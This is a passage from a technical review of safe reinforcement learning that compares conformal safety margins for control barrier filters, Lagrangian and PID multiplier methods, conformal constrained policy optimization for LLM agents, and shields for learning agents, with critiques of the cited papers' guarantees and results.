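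The margin also made a difference. With quadrature features, the mobile robot collided with the disc both when it used the planner alone and when it used the barrier condition without a margin. The pendulum also left its safe set without the margin. But Zhou and colleagues show these comparisons as plotted paths and don't count collisions over repeated runs. Ten runs without a collision are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision probability as high as 26% per run.

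In a follow-up, *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated each experiment 100 times with α = 0.02. On a cart that balances a pole, 19% of learning runs had no violations with the barrier condition alone, compared with 100% with the conformal margin added. On a simulated quadrotor with wind and a wrong value for its mass, the figures were 0% and 98%. The violations without the margin were shallow, with an average lowest h of −0.013 for the cart and −0.029 for the quadrotor, so a modest correction was enough to prevent most of them.

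Neither paper compares an adaptive margin with a fixed one. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) does, using two simulated running robots with a speed limit, Walker and HalfCheetah, for which the learned model was poor. When the margin adapted during training, the trained Walker broke the limit on 2.4% of steps and the trained HalfCheetah on 0.0%. When the margin stayed fixed at its initial calibrated value, the rates were 31.9% and 72.3%. This is strong evidence for adapting the margin when the model is poor.

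The advantage over Gaussian formulas is less well tested, because Zhou and colleagues used Gaussian noise in all of these simulations, in both papers. The experiments show that the margin works when the model is wrong, but not how well it works when the noise has heavy tails or changes over time.

### A per-step promise from a long-run rule

Theorem 1 in the 2025 paper states that if a control's predicted slack is at least q, the barrier condition holds at that step with probability at least 1 − α. The proof starts from the claim that the actual slack lies within q of the predicted slack with probability at least 1 − α. When it does, a predicted slack of at least q means the actual slack is at least zero.

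The second part is correct. The first is the guarantee of split conformal prediction, which requires exchangeable data. Zhou and colleagues use ACI because a learning robot's data are not exchangeable, but ACI bounds only the long-run average miss rate, so the theorem doesn't follow. The theorem also sets q using the fixed target α rather than the working level that ACI adjusts. For 300 scores and α = 0.05, that makes q the 286th smallest score.

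In later work the group uses the working level. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, also describe the adaptive method's coverage as asymptotic, meaning that it holds in the limit of a long run, but they still state a probability for each step. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, make a more careful claim. Their margin holds at the target rate only in the long run, and only if the controller always has an admissible control. They also extend coverage from one step to the controller's whole planning horizon by keeping several thresholds and using them in turn. Each threshold bounds the model error accumulated over the upcoming horizon, and the method updates it once that horizon has passed.

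A weaker version of Theorem 1 holds. If some control passes at every step and the robot carries its working level over between episodes, then in the long run the barrier condition fails on at most about a fraction α of steps. The mobile robot takes 15,000 steps per learning run, so this allows about 750 failures.

Even the per-step version would be a modest guarantee, since 5% of a 300-step episode is 15 steps. The Gaussian formula of Luo and colleagues covers the whole episode but requires a wider margin. With the mobile robot's noise, δ = 0.05 and the slope of h at the disc's edge, that margin is 0.074. A margin that covers exactly 95% of single-step errors there would be 0.024 if the model were perfect. The conformal margin therefore looks smaller partly because its guarantee is weaker.

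### Zero violations with a 5% target

The robots had no violations, even though the target allows misses on 5% of steps. This does not necessarily mean the margin was far too wide, because a miss, a failure of the barrier condition and a violation are different events. In the worked example, h is 0.10, the predicted next h is 0.07 and q is 0.015. A miss occurs if the next h is below 0.055 or above 0.085. The barrier condition fails if the next h is below 0.05. The robot hits the obstacle only if the next h is below zero, which takes an error more than four times as large as the margin.

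For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose the planner pushes the robot toward the obstacle at every step, so the filter holds the predicted slack at q. Each new h is then half the old one, plus q, plus a random error. If the errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation s, h settles around 2q with a standard deviation of about 1.15s. Setting q to 1.96s gives exactly 95% coverage, and the robot would violate the constraint on about one step in 2,900. If q were only s, coverage would drop to 68%, but the robot would still violate the constraint on only about 4% of steps.

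Most of the protection in this example comes from the barrier condition, which makes the robot slow down early. The robot in the experiments was also near the disc for only part of each episode. We would therefore expect zero violations if the margin had the intended coverage, but they could also occur with much lower coverage. Zhou and colleagues don't report the actual coverage, which would distinguish the two cases.

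The same problem affects the 98% figure for the quadrotor. In the follow-up, Zhou and colleagues present their results as consistent with the failure probability of 0.02. But that probability applies to a single step, and the 98% is the share of entire learning runs without a violation. A robot with an independent 2% chance of a violation at each step would complete even one 300-step episode without a violation only about once in 430 attempts. The result is far better than the target requires, so it can't confirm that the margin meets the target closely.

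Kushwaha and Biron reach a similar conclusion from measurements. They point out that an error larger than the margin matters only if the chosen action was close to the limit. In their quadrotor tasks, at most 3% of steps were that close, and after training they could remove the margin without losing safety or reward. On Walker and HalfCheetah, where 69% and 99% of steps were close to the limit, the size of the margin mattered a great deal.

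The margin in the 2025 paper may still have been wider than necessary near the disc. Because h is based on squared distance, the same noise changes it twice as much when the robot is twice as far from the disc's centre. The robot pools its scores from the whole episode, so the large errors from open space widen the margin at the disc's edge, where errors are smaller. The score also counts large errors as misses when the robot is safer than predicted. For Gaussian errors, covering 95% in both directions takes a margin of 1.96 standard deviations, while 1.64 would be enough if only errors in the dangerous direction counted as misses.

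Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on quantile intervals that a single symmetric margin often makes a robot overly cautious. They replace it with learned lower and upper quantiles that vary with the state. The conformal score measures how far the outcome falls outside these quantiles. The margin can therefore be narrow where the model predicts well and wide where it doesn't.

### Where the efficiency comes from

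The title of the 2025 paper describes its method as efficient in both computation and samples. The computational gain is real, and most of it comes from the Fourier features. After 50 episodes of 300 steps, a Gaussian process has 15,000 data points. The computation it needs grows with the cube of that number, so it is 125,000 times as high as after the first episode. With 200 features, the robot only has to invert a 200-by-200 matrix, however much data it collects. The Gaussian process's measured training time rose with the number of episodes, while both kinds of Fourier features scaled well.

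The conformal margin helps a little with speed. It takes almost no time to compute, and q is constant while the filter searches for a control. The uncertainty of a Gaussian process changes with the control, which makes the search harder. The reported timings don't isolate this benefit, because both versions of the filter in the follow-up used the same conformal margin. Zhou and colleagues cut the filter's solving time from 2.51 to 0.38 milliseconds on the cart-pole and from 3.27 to 0.44 on the quadrotor. The faster version used features that keep the predicted motion linear in the control, which allowed a faster type of solver.

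The evidence on sample efficiency is weaker. On the pendulum, the Gaussian process needed the fewest episodes to reach the reward obtained with the true dynamics. Quadrature features, which approximate the Gaussian process, needed more episodes but ended with a higher reward, and random features needed the most episodes. The safe data collected before the first episode should also count toward the total number of samples, but Zhou and colleagues don't say how much they used.

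Thompson sampling probably accounts for much of the learning speed. Luo and colleagues tested it without a conformal margin on a simulated robot in an unknown wind field with no obstacle. After 10 episodes, the robot's reward was −118.6, close to the −117.6 it could get with the true wind model. When it always used the best-fit model instead of a randomly drawn one, it never discovered a helpful stretch of wind and got only −152.0. Kakade and colleagues, also without a conformal margin, found something similar in a maze. At its best setting, their method reached the goal in every run, after 25 episodes on average, while a model-based method without deliberate exploration did not reach it in 50 episodes.

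In the 2026 follow-up, Zhou and colleagues switched off the conformal margin for the comparison they present as evidence of sample efficiency. Neither of their two reinforcement-learning papers tests whether the robot learns faster under a different threshold rule, such as a fixed margin or other step sizes.

The theoretical claim of sample efficiency rests on a bound on regret, the accumulated gap between the cost paid while learning and the cost of the best policy. After T episodes, the expected regret is at most

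Õ(√(P(P + n + K)K³T)),

where Õ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Because the bound grows with √T, the average regret per episode shrinks toward zero. Zhou and colleagues take this bound from Luo and colleagues, who adapted it from the analysis of LC³. It contains no α, no q and no step size, so it can't show that an adaptive threshold saves samples.

The bound also brings back assumptions that the conformal margin was supposed to remove. The LC³ analysis requires Gaussian noise and assumes that the robot can find the best combination of policy and plausible model in each episode, which is computationally intractable in general. Kakade and colleagues instead used Thompson sampling in their experiments, and they only conjecture that a comparable bound holds for it.

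A margin can also add to the regret. If noise keeps q above zero forever, the robot may have to take a slightly longer route in every episode, and the added regret then grows in proportion to T, faster than √T. Luo and colleagues avoid this by comparing the robot with the best policy that keeps the same fixed margin. Zhou and colleagues use a margin that changes with the data, and their proof doesn't account for the regret this adds.

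The bound is far too loose to describe the experiments. For the mobile robot, P is 200, n is 2, K is 300 and T is 50, so the bound is about 11.6 million before constants and logarithms. If the cost per step is between 0 and 1, as this form of the bound assumes, the regret can't exceed 15,000 even if the robot learns nothing. The bound drops below that limit only after about 30 million episodes.

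## The case for Lagrangian methods

Zhou and colleagues' robot needs a rough physics model, safe starting data and, at every step, a control that passes the check. A Lagrangian method needs none of these. The agent can start with a random policy, and it records the reward and cost of whatever it does. The learning algorithm then changes the policy to get more reward and less cost. Nothing blocks the agent's actions, so it doesn't need a fallback policy. The drawback is that the agent finds out which actions are costly by taking them.

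According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Lagrangian methods are often the most practical way to train constrained policies. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the SafePO code library, shows how to add the method to an existing algorithm in a few lines. Most of the extra computation goes into a cost critic, a neural network that predicts future cost just as a standard critic predicts future reward.

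Supporters also like that the agent learns about reward and cost together. In *SoNIC*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that a safety filter changes the agent's actions after it chooses them, without improving what the agent learns. For example, a robot may take the shortest way to its goal, straight into a crowd. By the time a one-step filter rejects an action, the crowd may have closed around the robot. A policy trained on both reward and cost can learn to go around the crowd.

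### From a limit to a penalty

In a constrained Markov decision process, let J be a policy's expected total reward and J_C its expected total cost, which must stay at or below the limit d. The Lagrangian combines the two:

L = J − λ(J_C − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ works like a price on each unit of cost above the limit.

The problem can be viewed as a game in which one player picks a policy to make L large, and an opponent then picks λ to make it small. If the policy's cost is above d, the opponent can push L toward minus infinity by raising λ. If the cost is below d, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves L equal to J. The first player should therefore pick the highest-reward policy that keeps cost within d, which is also the solution to the original problem.

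Lagrangian methods reverse the order and solve

min over λ ≥ 0 of (max over policies of L).

This is easier because, for a fixed λ, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward replaced by reward minus λ times cost. Reversing the order can change the answer in general, but *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 proof by Santiago Paternain and coauthors that it doesn't here. The proof assumes that some policy stays strictly below the limit and that the search covers all policies, which is only approximately true with a neural network. The solution is a saddle point, a pair of a policy and a multiplier where neither can be improved while the other is held fixed.

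Nobody knows the right multiplier in advance, so the algorithm learns it along with the policy. L changes with λ at the rate −(J_C − d), and a small step that lowers L gives the update

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a step size. If the cost is above the limit, λ rises, and if the cost is below it, λ falls. The maximum keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for violations. Suppose the limit is 25, η is 0.035 and the average episode costs 50, as in SafePO's example. This rule then raises λ by 0.875.

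PPO-Lagrangian applies this to proximal policy optimization, which restricts how far the policy can move in one update. PPO scores each action by its advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the policy's average behaviour. PPO-Lagrangian computes one advantage for reward and one for cost, and uses

(reward advantage − λ × cost advantage)/(1 + λ).

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates from growing with the penalty. At λ = 0.875, reward has a weight of 53% and cost 47%.

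### Why the cost overshoots

As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past excess cost. Control engineers call this integral control, and it is known for reacting late. Suppose the robot's cost starts at 50 and the limit is 25. λ keeps rising until the cost comes down to 25, so the penalty is highest when the cost reaches the limit. The cost then falls well below 25, and the robot misses out on reward it could have earned safely. λ falls until the cost is back up to 25. The penalty is then at its lowest, so the cost rises above the limit again.

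Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw oscillations or slow-settling overshoot in most of the simulated environments they tried. The standard convergence proofs require the multiplier λ to change more slowly than the policy, and this slowness makes the problem worse. When Stooke and colleagues raised λ's learning rate, η, the oscillations shrank and eventually disappeared, but λ then swung between extremes and the agent earned less reward.

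Solving for λ exactly at each update wouldn't help either. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that L is linear in λ when the policy is fixed, so the exact solution is zero if the cost is below the limit and the largest allowed value if it is above. The penalty therefore begins only after the average cost has exceeded the limit. To fix this, the paper adds a quadratic term, which makes the multiplier respond smoothly.

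Stooke and colleagues' own remedy borrows the PID controller that also inspired conformal PID:

λ = max(0, K_P · excess + K_I · accumulated excess + K_D · rise in cost).

K_P, K_I and K_D are fixed weights. The K_P term drops as soon as the excess cost does, which damps the oscillations. The K_D term is zero when the cost is falling, but it can raise the penalty when the cost is climbing and still below the limit. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the ordinary update. In four environments, adding the K_P term reduced the total excess cost during training over a wide range of K_I. However, *Saute RL* (2022) reported no significant difference between the PID and ordinary versions, even after considerable tuning.

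In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the PID weights rarely transfer from one task to another. Their method estimates how much of the change in cost comes from sources other than λ, such as noise and the changing policy, and corrects for it. It also replaces the limit with a moving target that starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to d. The method cut the violation rate by up to 74% and the average cost by up to 67%. The moving target makes training smoother by allowing violations early on, which is fine in a simulator but much less so on a real robot.

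At each update, constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and coauthors introduced in 2017, considers only policies close to the current one. It picks the one with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the limit. It calculates a new multiplier each time, so no excess builds up from earlier updates. In theory, every policy during training nearly satisfies the constraint, but in practice CPO relies on estimates of reward and cost. Stooke and colleagues note that each update requires a time-consuming search, and they cite a 2019 comparison in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better.

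All of these methods limit average cost, which can hide very bad episodes. On a simulated car task in *Saute RL*, PID had the lowest average cost during training, at 13.72, compared with 16.75 for CPO and 16.65 for an ordinary multiplier. But PID also had the highest 99th percentile, the cost that 1% of episodes exceed, at 83, compared with 73 for CPO and 64 for the ordinary multiplier.

### Sensitivity to the multiplier and the limit

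Spoor and colleagues did 2,480 training runs on eight simulated tasks, each with 35 million steps. They first trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to map the trade-off between reward and cost. They then compared the best of these multipliers with the ordinary update and a PID update, for two cost limits per task. The table gives the reward for some of the tasks, with the cost in parentheses, both averaged over the last 5% of training and 10 random seeds.

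| Task | Cost limit | Fixed multiplier | Ordinary update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 10 | 43.4 (3.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) |
| PointGoal | 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) |
| PointGoal | 25 | 23.8 (25.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,669 (3.0) | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,132 (29.8) |
| Walker2d | 400 | 4,334 (410) | 3,400 (382) | 4,089 (418) |

No method was best in every case. The average final cost exceeded the limit in four of the 16 combinations of task and limit with the ordinary update, and in seven with each of the other methods. With the ordinary update, the cost was never more than 11% over the limit, whereas with PID it ended at nearly three times the limit on PointGoal. Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, without the derivative term, so a better-tuned controller might have done better.

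How much a stricter limit reduces the reward also depends on the task. With the ordinary update, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the reward by 71% on PointGoal and hardly changed it on PointCircle. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) tested limits from 0.1 to 0.001 and got the lowest cost and highest reward at 0.01. Looser limits made training unstable and stricter ones slowed it down, but the reward changed only slightly.

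Individual runs can also break a limit that the average satisfies. On the HalfCheetah task with a limit of 25, the ordinary update ended at an average cost of 22.3, with a standard deviation of 15.1 across runs. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need. This would also provide a safety margin, but the designer would have to guess its size rather than calibrate it.

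Other recent work confirms that settings don't carry over easily. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same rule to choose the largest multiplier for each of five environments, and the chosen values ranged from 1 to 30. *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of OmniSafe, another code library, warns that a large starting multiplier or step size can lead to low reward, and a small one to constraint violations.

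Settings unrelated to the multiplier can matter just as much. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) combined a multiplier with soft actor-critic. On PointGoal, raising the policy's learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.0003 reduced the reward to about zero. In another run, the cost critic's estimate fell to around −800, although the true cost had to be between 0 and 100. Because the policy was trained to minimise that estimate, training favoured actions whose cost the critic underestimated, and the reward collapsed. Preventing the critic from predicting negative costs fixed the problem.

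### The multiplier beside ACI

ACI lowers its working level when misses exceed the target rate, and the multiplier rises when cost exceeds its limit. Both rules add up past excess and feed it back, and the telescoping argument works for both. Taking the maximum with zero can only raise λ, so each update satisfies

λ(t+1) ≥ λ(t) + η(J_C(t) − d).

Adding up T updates and rearranging gives

average excess cost ≤ (λ(T+1) − λ(1))/(ηT).

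This is useful only if λ stays bounded. Suppose pillars surround the robot so closely that no policy can get its cost below 30, and the limit is 25. λ then rises by at least 5η at every update, so the upper bound on the average excess is always at least 5. λ can also keep growing when a safe policy exists but the learning algorithm fails to find it.

The bound is useful only if the policy responds to the penalty. Suppose the cost never exceeds the limit by more than 75, and doesn't exceed it at all in any update where λ is at least 1. If λ starts at zero and η = 0.035, λ can then never rise above 1 + 0.035 × 75, or about 3.6. Spoor and colleagues' runs had 1,750 updates of 20,000 steps each, so the average excess would be at most 0.06. But the oscillations show that real policies respond late, so the true bound is looser, and nobody knows in advance how large λ must be.

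ACI needs no such assumption, because an infinite margin forces coverage without any learning. A multiplier can do the same only if some penalty is large enough to make the agent become safe, and whether one exists depends on the agent and its environment. Assuming that one does is close to the "eventually safe" assumption of conformal decision theory. Many implementations also cap λ, often at 100. Once λ reaches the cap, the inequality above can fail, just as ACI loses its guarantee when the user caps the margin.

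More importantly, the two rules control different quantities. The multiplier controls expected cost, which is what the designer cares about, but only on average over training, so cautious policies late in training can offset dangerous ones early on. ACI controls only how often predictions miss by more than the margin, and it does nothing to make the policy safer.

ACI also reacts much sooner because it can update after every prediction, whereas Spoor and colleagues' agents collected 20,000 steps before each change in λ. If episodes last 1,000 steps and contain 50 violations each, the agent commits 1,000 violations before λ first changes.

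### Conformal uncertainty as a training cost

The two rules control different things, so a designer can use both. SoNIC and its successor, *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), do this for a robot crossing a crowd. The simulated area is 12 metres by 12 metres, with 20 pedestrians who often change direction and don't avoid the robot.

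A prediction model forecasts each pedestrian's next five positions. A version of ACI maintains a radius around each forecast that should contain the true position 90% of the time. It runs three step sizes in parallel and favours whichever has recently worked best. Measured coverage was between 90.2% and 92.3%, depending on how far ahead the model predicted.

The policy receives these radii as inputs along with the forecasts, so it can learn to keep away from people who are hard to predict. The radii also help define the cost. Each pedestrian has a circle around their current position and around each of their first two forecast positions, and the forecast circles grow with the ACI radius. The cost at each step is proportional to the robot's deepest intrusion into any circle. PPO-Lagrangian trains the policy to keep the total intrusion to about 16 centimetres per episode on average.

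Yao and colleagues limit intrusions rather than collisions because intrusions give the agent feedback much more often. A collision comes only at the end of an episode, so it gives the agent little information about which earlier action caused it. Yao and colleagues also contrast their constraint, which limits a total over an episode, with the condition of a control barrier function, which applies at each step.

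In the conditions it was trained for, the robot reached its goal in 96.93% of episodes. Yao and colleagues also tested it in three changed settings: one in which a fifth of the pedestrians could walk at up to 2 metres per second instead of 1.5, one with a different model of how pedestrians move, and one with pedestrians in tight groups. The table shows the share of episodes with a collision. Yao and colleagues did not test every version with groups.

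| Version | As trained | Rushing | New movement model | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, no ACI | 7.33% | 25.81% | 4.32% | 28.93% |
| ACI radii as inputs | 5.92% | 23.04% | 2.59% | 16.88% |
| ACI inputs and a fixed penalty for intrusions | 5.09% | 19.47% | 1.60% | – |
| ACI inputs and a limit on collisions | 5.71% | 17.31% | 2.99% | – |
| ACI inputs and a limit on intrusions | 2.93% | 12.75% | 1.04% | 5.71% |

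The full method did best in every setting, and its advantage was largest with groups. Still, its collision rate with rushing pedestrians was more than four times its rate in training conditions. ACI widens the circles when people become harder to predict, but no filter stops the robot from entering them.

The full method was also slower, taking 17.5 seconds to reach the goal, compared with 13.5 for the version with a fixed penalty. Some of its advantage may therefore come from trading more speed for safety, and not from the adaptive multiplier. When Yao and colleagues doubled the cost limit, the full method took 13.6 seconds and had collisions in 5.44% of episodes, about the same as the fixed penalty's 13.5 seconds and 5.09%. This suggests that a larger fixed penalty might have worked as well, though the evidence is weak because the tests at other limits used only one training seed. The practical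 benefit of the Lagrangian version is that the designer can set a limit in centimetres instead of searching for the right penalty.

It is also unclear how much the conformal calibration contributes to the cost, because no version in the table trains with a limit on intrusions into circles of a fixed size. The clearest evidence for ACI comes from comparing the first two rows, where adding the radii as inputs reduced collisions in all four settings.

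A learned limit on cost applies only to the environment in which the agent learned it. Yao and colleagues also trained their robot among pedestrians who stepped aside for it, and it collided in 0.93% of episodes. The same policy collided in 49.52% of episodes when tested among pedestrians who ignored it, because it had learned to rely on people getting out of the way. All 20 million training steps, and therefore the early collisions, took place in simulation. Yao and colleagues then ran the policy trained among inattentive pedestrians on a real robot without further learning.

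### Coverage as the constraint

In the crowd example, ACI helps define the cost, whereas *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) makes coverage the constraint. Its agent answers questions using a cheap language model, such as Llama-2-7B, and an expensive one, GPT-4o. In each round, the cheap model reasons and gives an answer, and the expensive model judges that answer and offers its own. A small neural network then accepts one of the answers or starts another round, up to four rounds in total. The goal is to spend as little as possible while keeping coverage at 90%.

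The network gives each of the three actions a probability. The agent follows every action whose probability is at least a threshold κ and collects the resulting answers into a set. The set counts as covered if it contains the right answer, or if no sequence of actions would have produced it. Because of the second condition, 90% coverage doesn't mean that the agent finds the right answer to 90% of questions.

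Training alternates between a CPO-style step, which changes the network to reduce spending while keeping estimated coverage high, and an online conformal rule, which adjusts κ after each episode. A miss should lower κ so that more actions qualify, but the paper's formula has the opposite sign, presumably by mistake. The steps in κ shrink over time, so coverage converges to the target if the questions are independent draws from one distribution and the policy converges.

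The policy step alone can't guarantee coverage, because its constraint requires only an upper bound on coverage to be at least 90%, and actual coverage may be lower. Si and colleagues therefore finish by freezing the network and choosing a final κ on 200 held-out questions, which is ordinary split conformal prediction. With the policy fixed, the calibration and new questions are exchangeable, so the guarantee no longer depends on whether training converged. With 200 questions, though, true coverage would typically vary by about 2 percentage points around the target.

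They compared the method with ordinary CPO, which gives one answer, and with two versions that add a conformal threshold to a CPO policy without training the policy for it. The results below are for Llama-2-7B on two question sets, HotpotQA and MMLU. Spending is in US cents for the whole 200-question test set.

| Method | HotpotQA: spending | Coverage | Answers per set | MMLU: spending | Coverage | Answers per set |
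|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, single answer | 4.70 | 83.2% | 1.00 | 9.17 | 70.0% | 1.00 |
| CPO, calibrated afterwards | 7.84 | 90.5% | 2.19 | 22.25 | 90.2% | 4.20 |
| CPO, online threshold | 7.48 | 89.7% | 2.38 | 19.07 | 90.1% | 3.46 |
| Conformal CPO | 6.55 | 90.2% | 2.35 | 7.95 | 92.0% | 2.14 |

Training the policy and threshold together saved 12% on HotpotQA and 58% on MMLU compared with the cheaper of the two add-on versions. With a newer base model, Llama-3.2-3B, the savings were 12% and 8%. Si and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary CPO learns to be almost certain of one action, so a small change in κ adds either no actions or many, which makes the policy hard to calibrate. Training with the threshold in place avoids these jumps.

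The method reaches 90% partly by giving more than two answers per question, which is less useful than one right answer. On HotpotQA with Llama-2-7B, ordinary CPO met the lower target of 80% with single answers, and the conformal version spent almost the same amount.

This approach suits an agent that can stop learning before anyone relies on it, because a wrong answer during training does no harm. A robot that keeps learning on the job never has a frozen policy to calibrate.

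## The case for shields, and shields with conformal thresholds

A Lagrangian agent learns to avoid violations by committing them during training. A shield can prevent them from the first step if someone can supply a sound model of the dynamics that matter for safety. The shield uses this model to block every action that could lead to a violation, and the agent learns everything else, such as the fastest route to its goal, by trial and error.

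The model can be much simpler than the real environment. A model for keeping a robot away from a pillar has to cover how fast the robot can move, turn and brake, but not how much power the motors use or what the reward is.

### From a specification to a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield for a learning agent automatically. One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while a valve is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent controls the valve and tries to save heating energy, without knowing in advance how energy use depends on the water level.

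The designer writes the safety specification in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events. The designer also supplies an abstraction, which is a finite model of everything the environment might do after each action. The rest is automatic:

1. Turn the specification into an automaton, a machine whose state records as much of the past as the rules require (here, how recently the valve changed). Breaking a rule leads to an error state.
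2. Combine the automaton and the abstraction into a game. On each turn, the environment makes any move that the abstraction allows, and the agent picks an action. The tank's game has 602 states.
3. Discard the error states, and then every state from which the environment could force the game into a discarded state whatever the agent does. Repeat until no more states drop out. From any state that remains, the agent can stay safe forever.
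4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that are certain to lead to another remaining state.

The resulting shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so a tank at 93 litres would reach 99, but one at 94 would reach the limit of 100. The agent also can't close the valve below 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain away before it can open the valve again. These early limits follow from the search. A control barrier function also makes an agent act early, but somebody first has to find a suitable function.

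The shield also interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some behaviour allowed by the abstraction could then lead to a violation that no later action could prevent. A vaguer abstraction allows more behaviours, so the shield blocks more actions.

### Restricting the choice or overriding it

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. The post-posed shield also works with a finished policy that can't be retrained, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

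When a shield overrides an action, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn about the action it chose but didn't take. One option is to punish the agent for the choice. Another is to credit the rejected action with the reward that the replacement earned, but then the agent may never stop proposing unsafe actions, because it can still earn reward for them as long as the shield replaces them. Under either rule, the shield has to stay on after training.

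The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one. This lets the agent learn about several actions in one step. In a grid world with a moving opponent, the only agent to find the best route ranked three actions instead of proposing one, and was not punished for unsafe ones.

### Faster learning

Shields did not slow learning in these early tests. In a simulated driving task, the shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. The water-tank agents also learned faster with a shield. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made no difference to the score. The shields for the driving, grid-world and water-tank tasks each took about two seconds or less to compute.

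In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) found the same when the agent can't see its exact state. Their shield tracks every state the agent might be in, given its observations and actions so far, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. They tested it on six grid-based tasks with rare rewards. The table shows the average number of episodes per task that contained a violation when the agent trained for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a basic policy-learning algorithm.

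| Training setup | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield, then a sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield, then a gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

The shield also sped up learning in most tasks, because the agent lost fewer episodes to early failures. In a maze of traps, an unshielded agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps. A shielded one couldn't crash, and it found the exit by chance after about 47 steps, which gave it a reward to learn from. The results of gradually switching off the shield suggest that an agent can learn most of what the shield enforces, but not all of it.

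The speed-up depends on how often the shield has something to block. In the Evade task, where the agent has to escape a faster robot, the shield seldom ruled out an action that mattered, and learning hardly improved. An agent moving at random reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it.

### What the model has to get right

The shield's guarantee holds only while the environment behaves in ways the abstraction allows. If the water tank springs a leak, the shield's limits are wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable because blocking unsafe actions requires some idea of which actions are unsafe.

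Carr and colleagues need a model that lists the possible transitions, but not their probabilities. If the specification only says which states to avoid, including transitions that never occur makes the shield stricter but not less safe. Leaving out a real transition can make the shield unsafe.

The other drawback is computation. The game contains a state for every combination of a specification state and an abstraction state, and the abstraction grows exponentially with the number of variables. A model that divides each of six variables into 100 values has a trillion states. Partial observability makes this worse because the shield has to work with sets of states. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, could not build Carr and colleagues' type of shield for a modified grid task with only 344 states, because the agent could reach too many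 sets of states.

### Shields that allow some risk

If the robot's wheels can slip in any direction at any time, no action near the pillar is completely safe, and a strict shield may block every action. For each action, a probabilistic shield uses the transition probabilities to calculate the lowest achievable chance of reaching an unsafe state within the next few steps. It then blocks the action if this chance is too high.

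A version that Nils Jansen and coauthors published in 2020 compares each action with the safest one available. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, object that this can't guarantee safety overall, because even the safest action in a state may be almost certain to fail. They apply the same absolute limit p in every state. If the agent starts in a safe state and always has an allowed action, they prove that its chance of a violation within m steps is at most

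1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

With p = 1%, this comes to 95% over 300 steps, the same as for the robot that slips at random. To keep it at 5%, p has to be about 1 in 5,850. Looking further ahead when computing the shield doesn't improve the bound, although it may help in a particular system. An absolute limit can also leave the agent in a state where the shield allows no action.

Instead of fixing the limit in advance, Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, derives it from the cumulative budget of a CMDP. At each step, the shield allows an action only if its cost is at most

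m(t) × (d − cost so far)/(steps left).

The factor m(t) is at most 1 and shrinks when traffic is dense or changing quickly. No step can use more than an equal share of the remaining budget, so the total stays within d in every run. An ordinary CMDP limits only the average over runs.

This threshold is adaptive but not conformal, because it depends on past costs and traffic rather than past prediction errors. The guarantee requires an accurate cost for every proposed action and a fallback whose cost is always within the limit.

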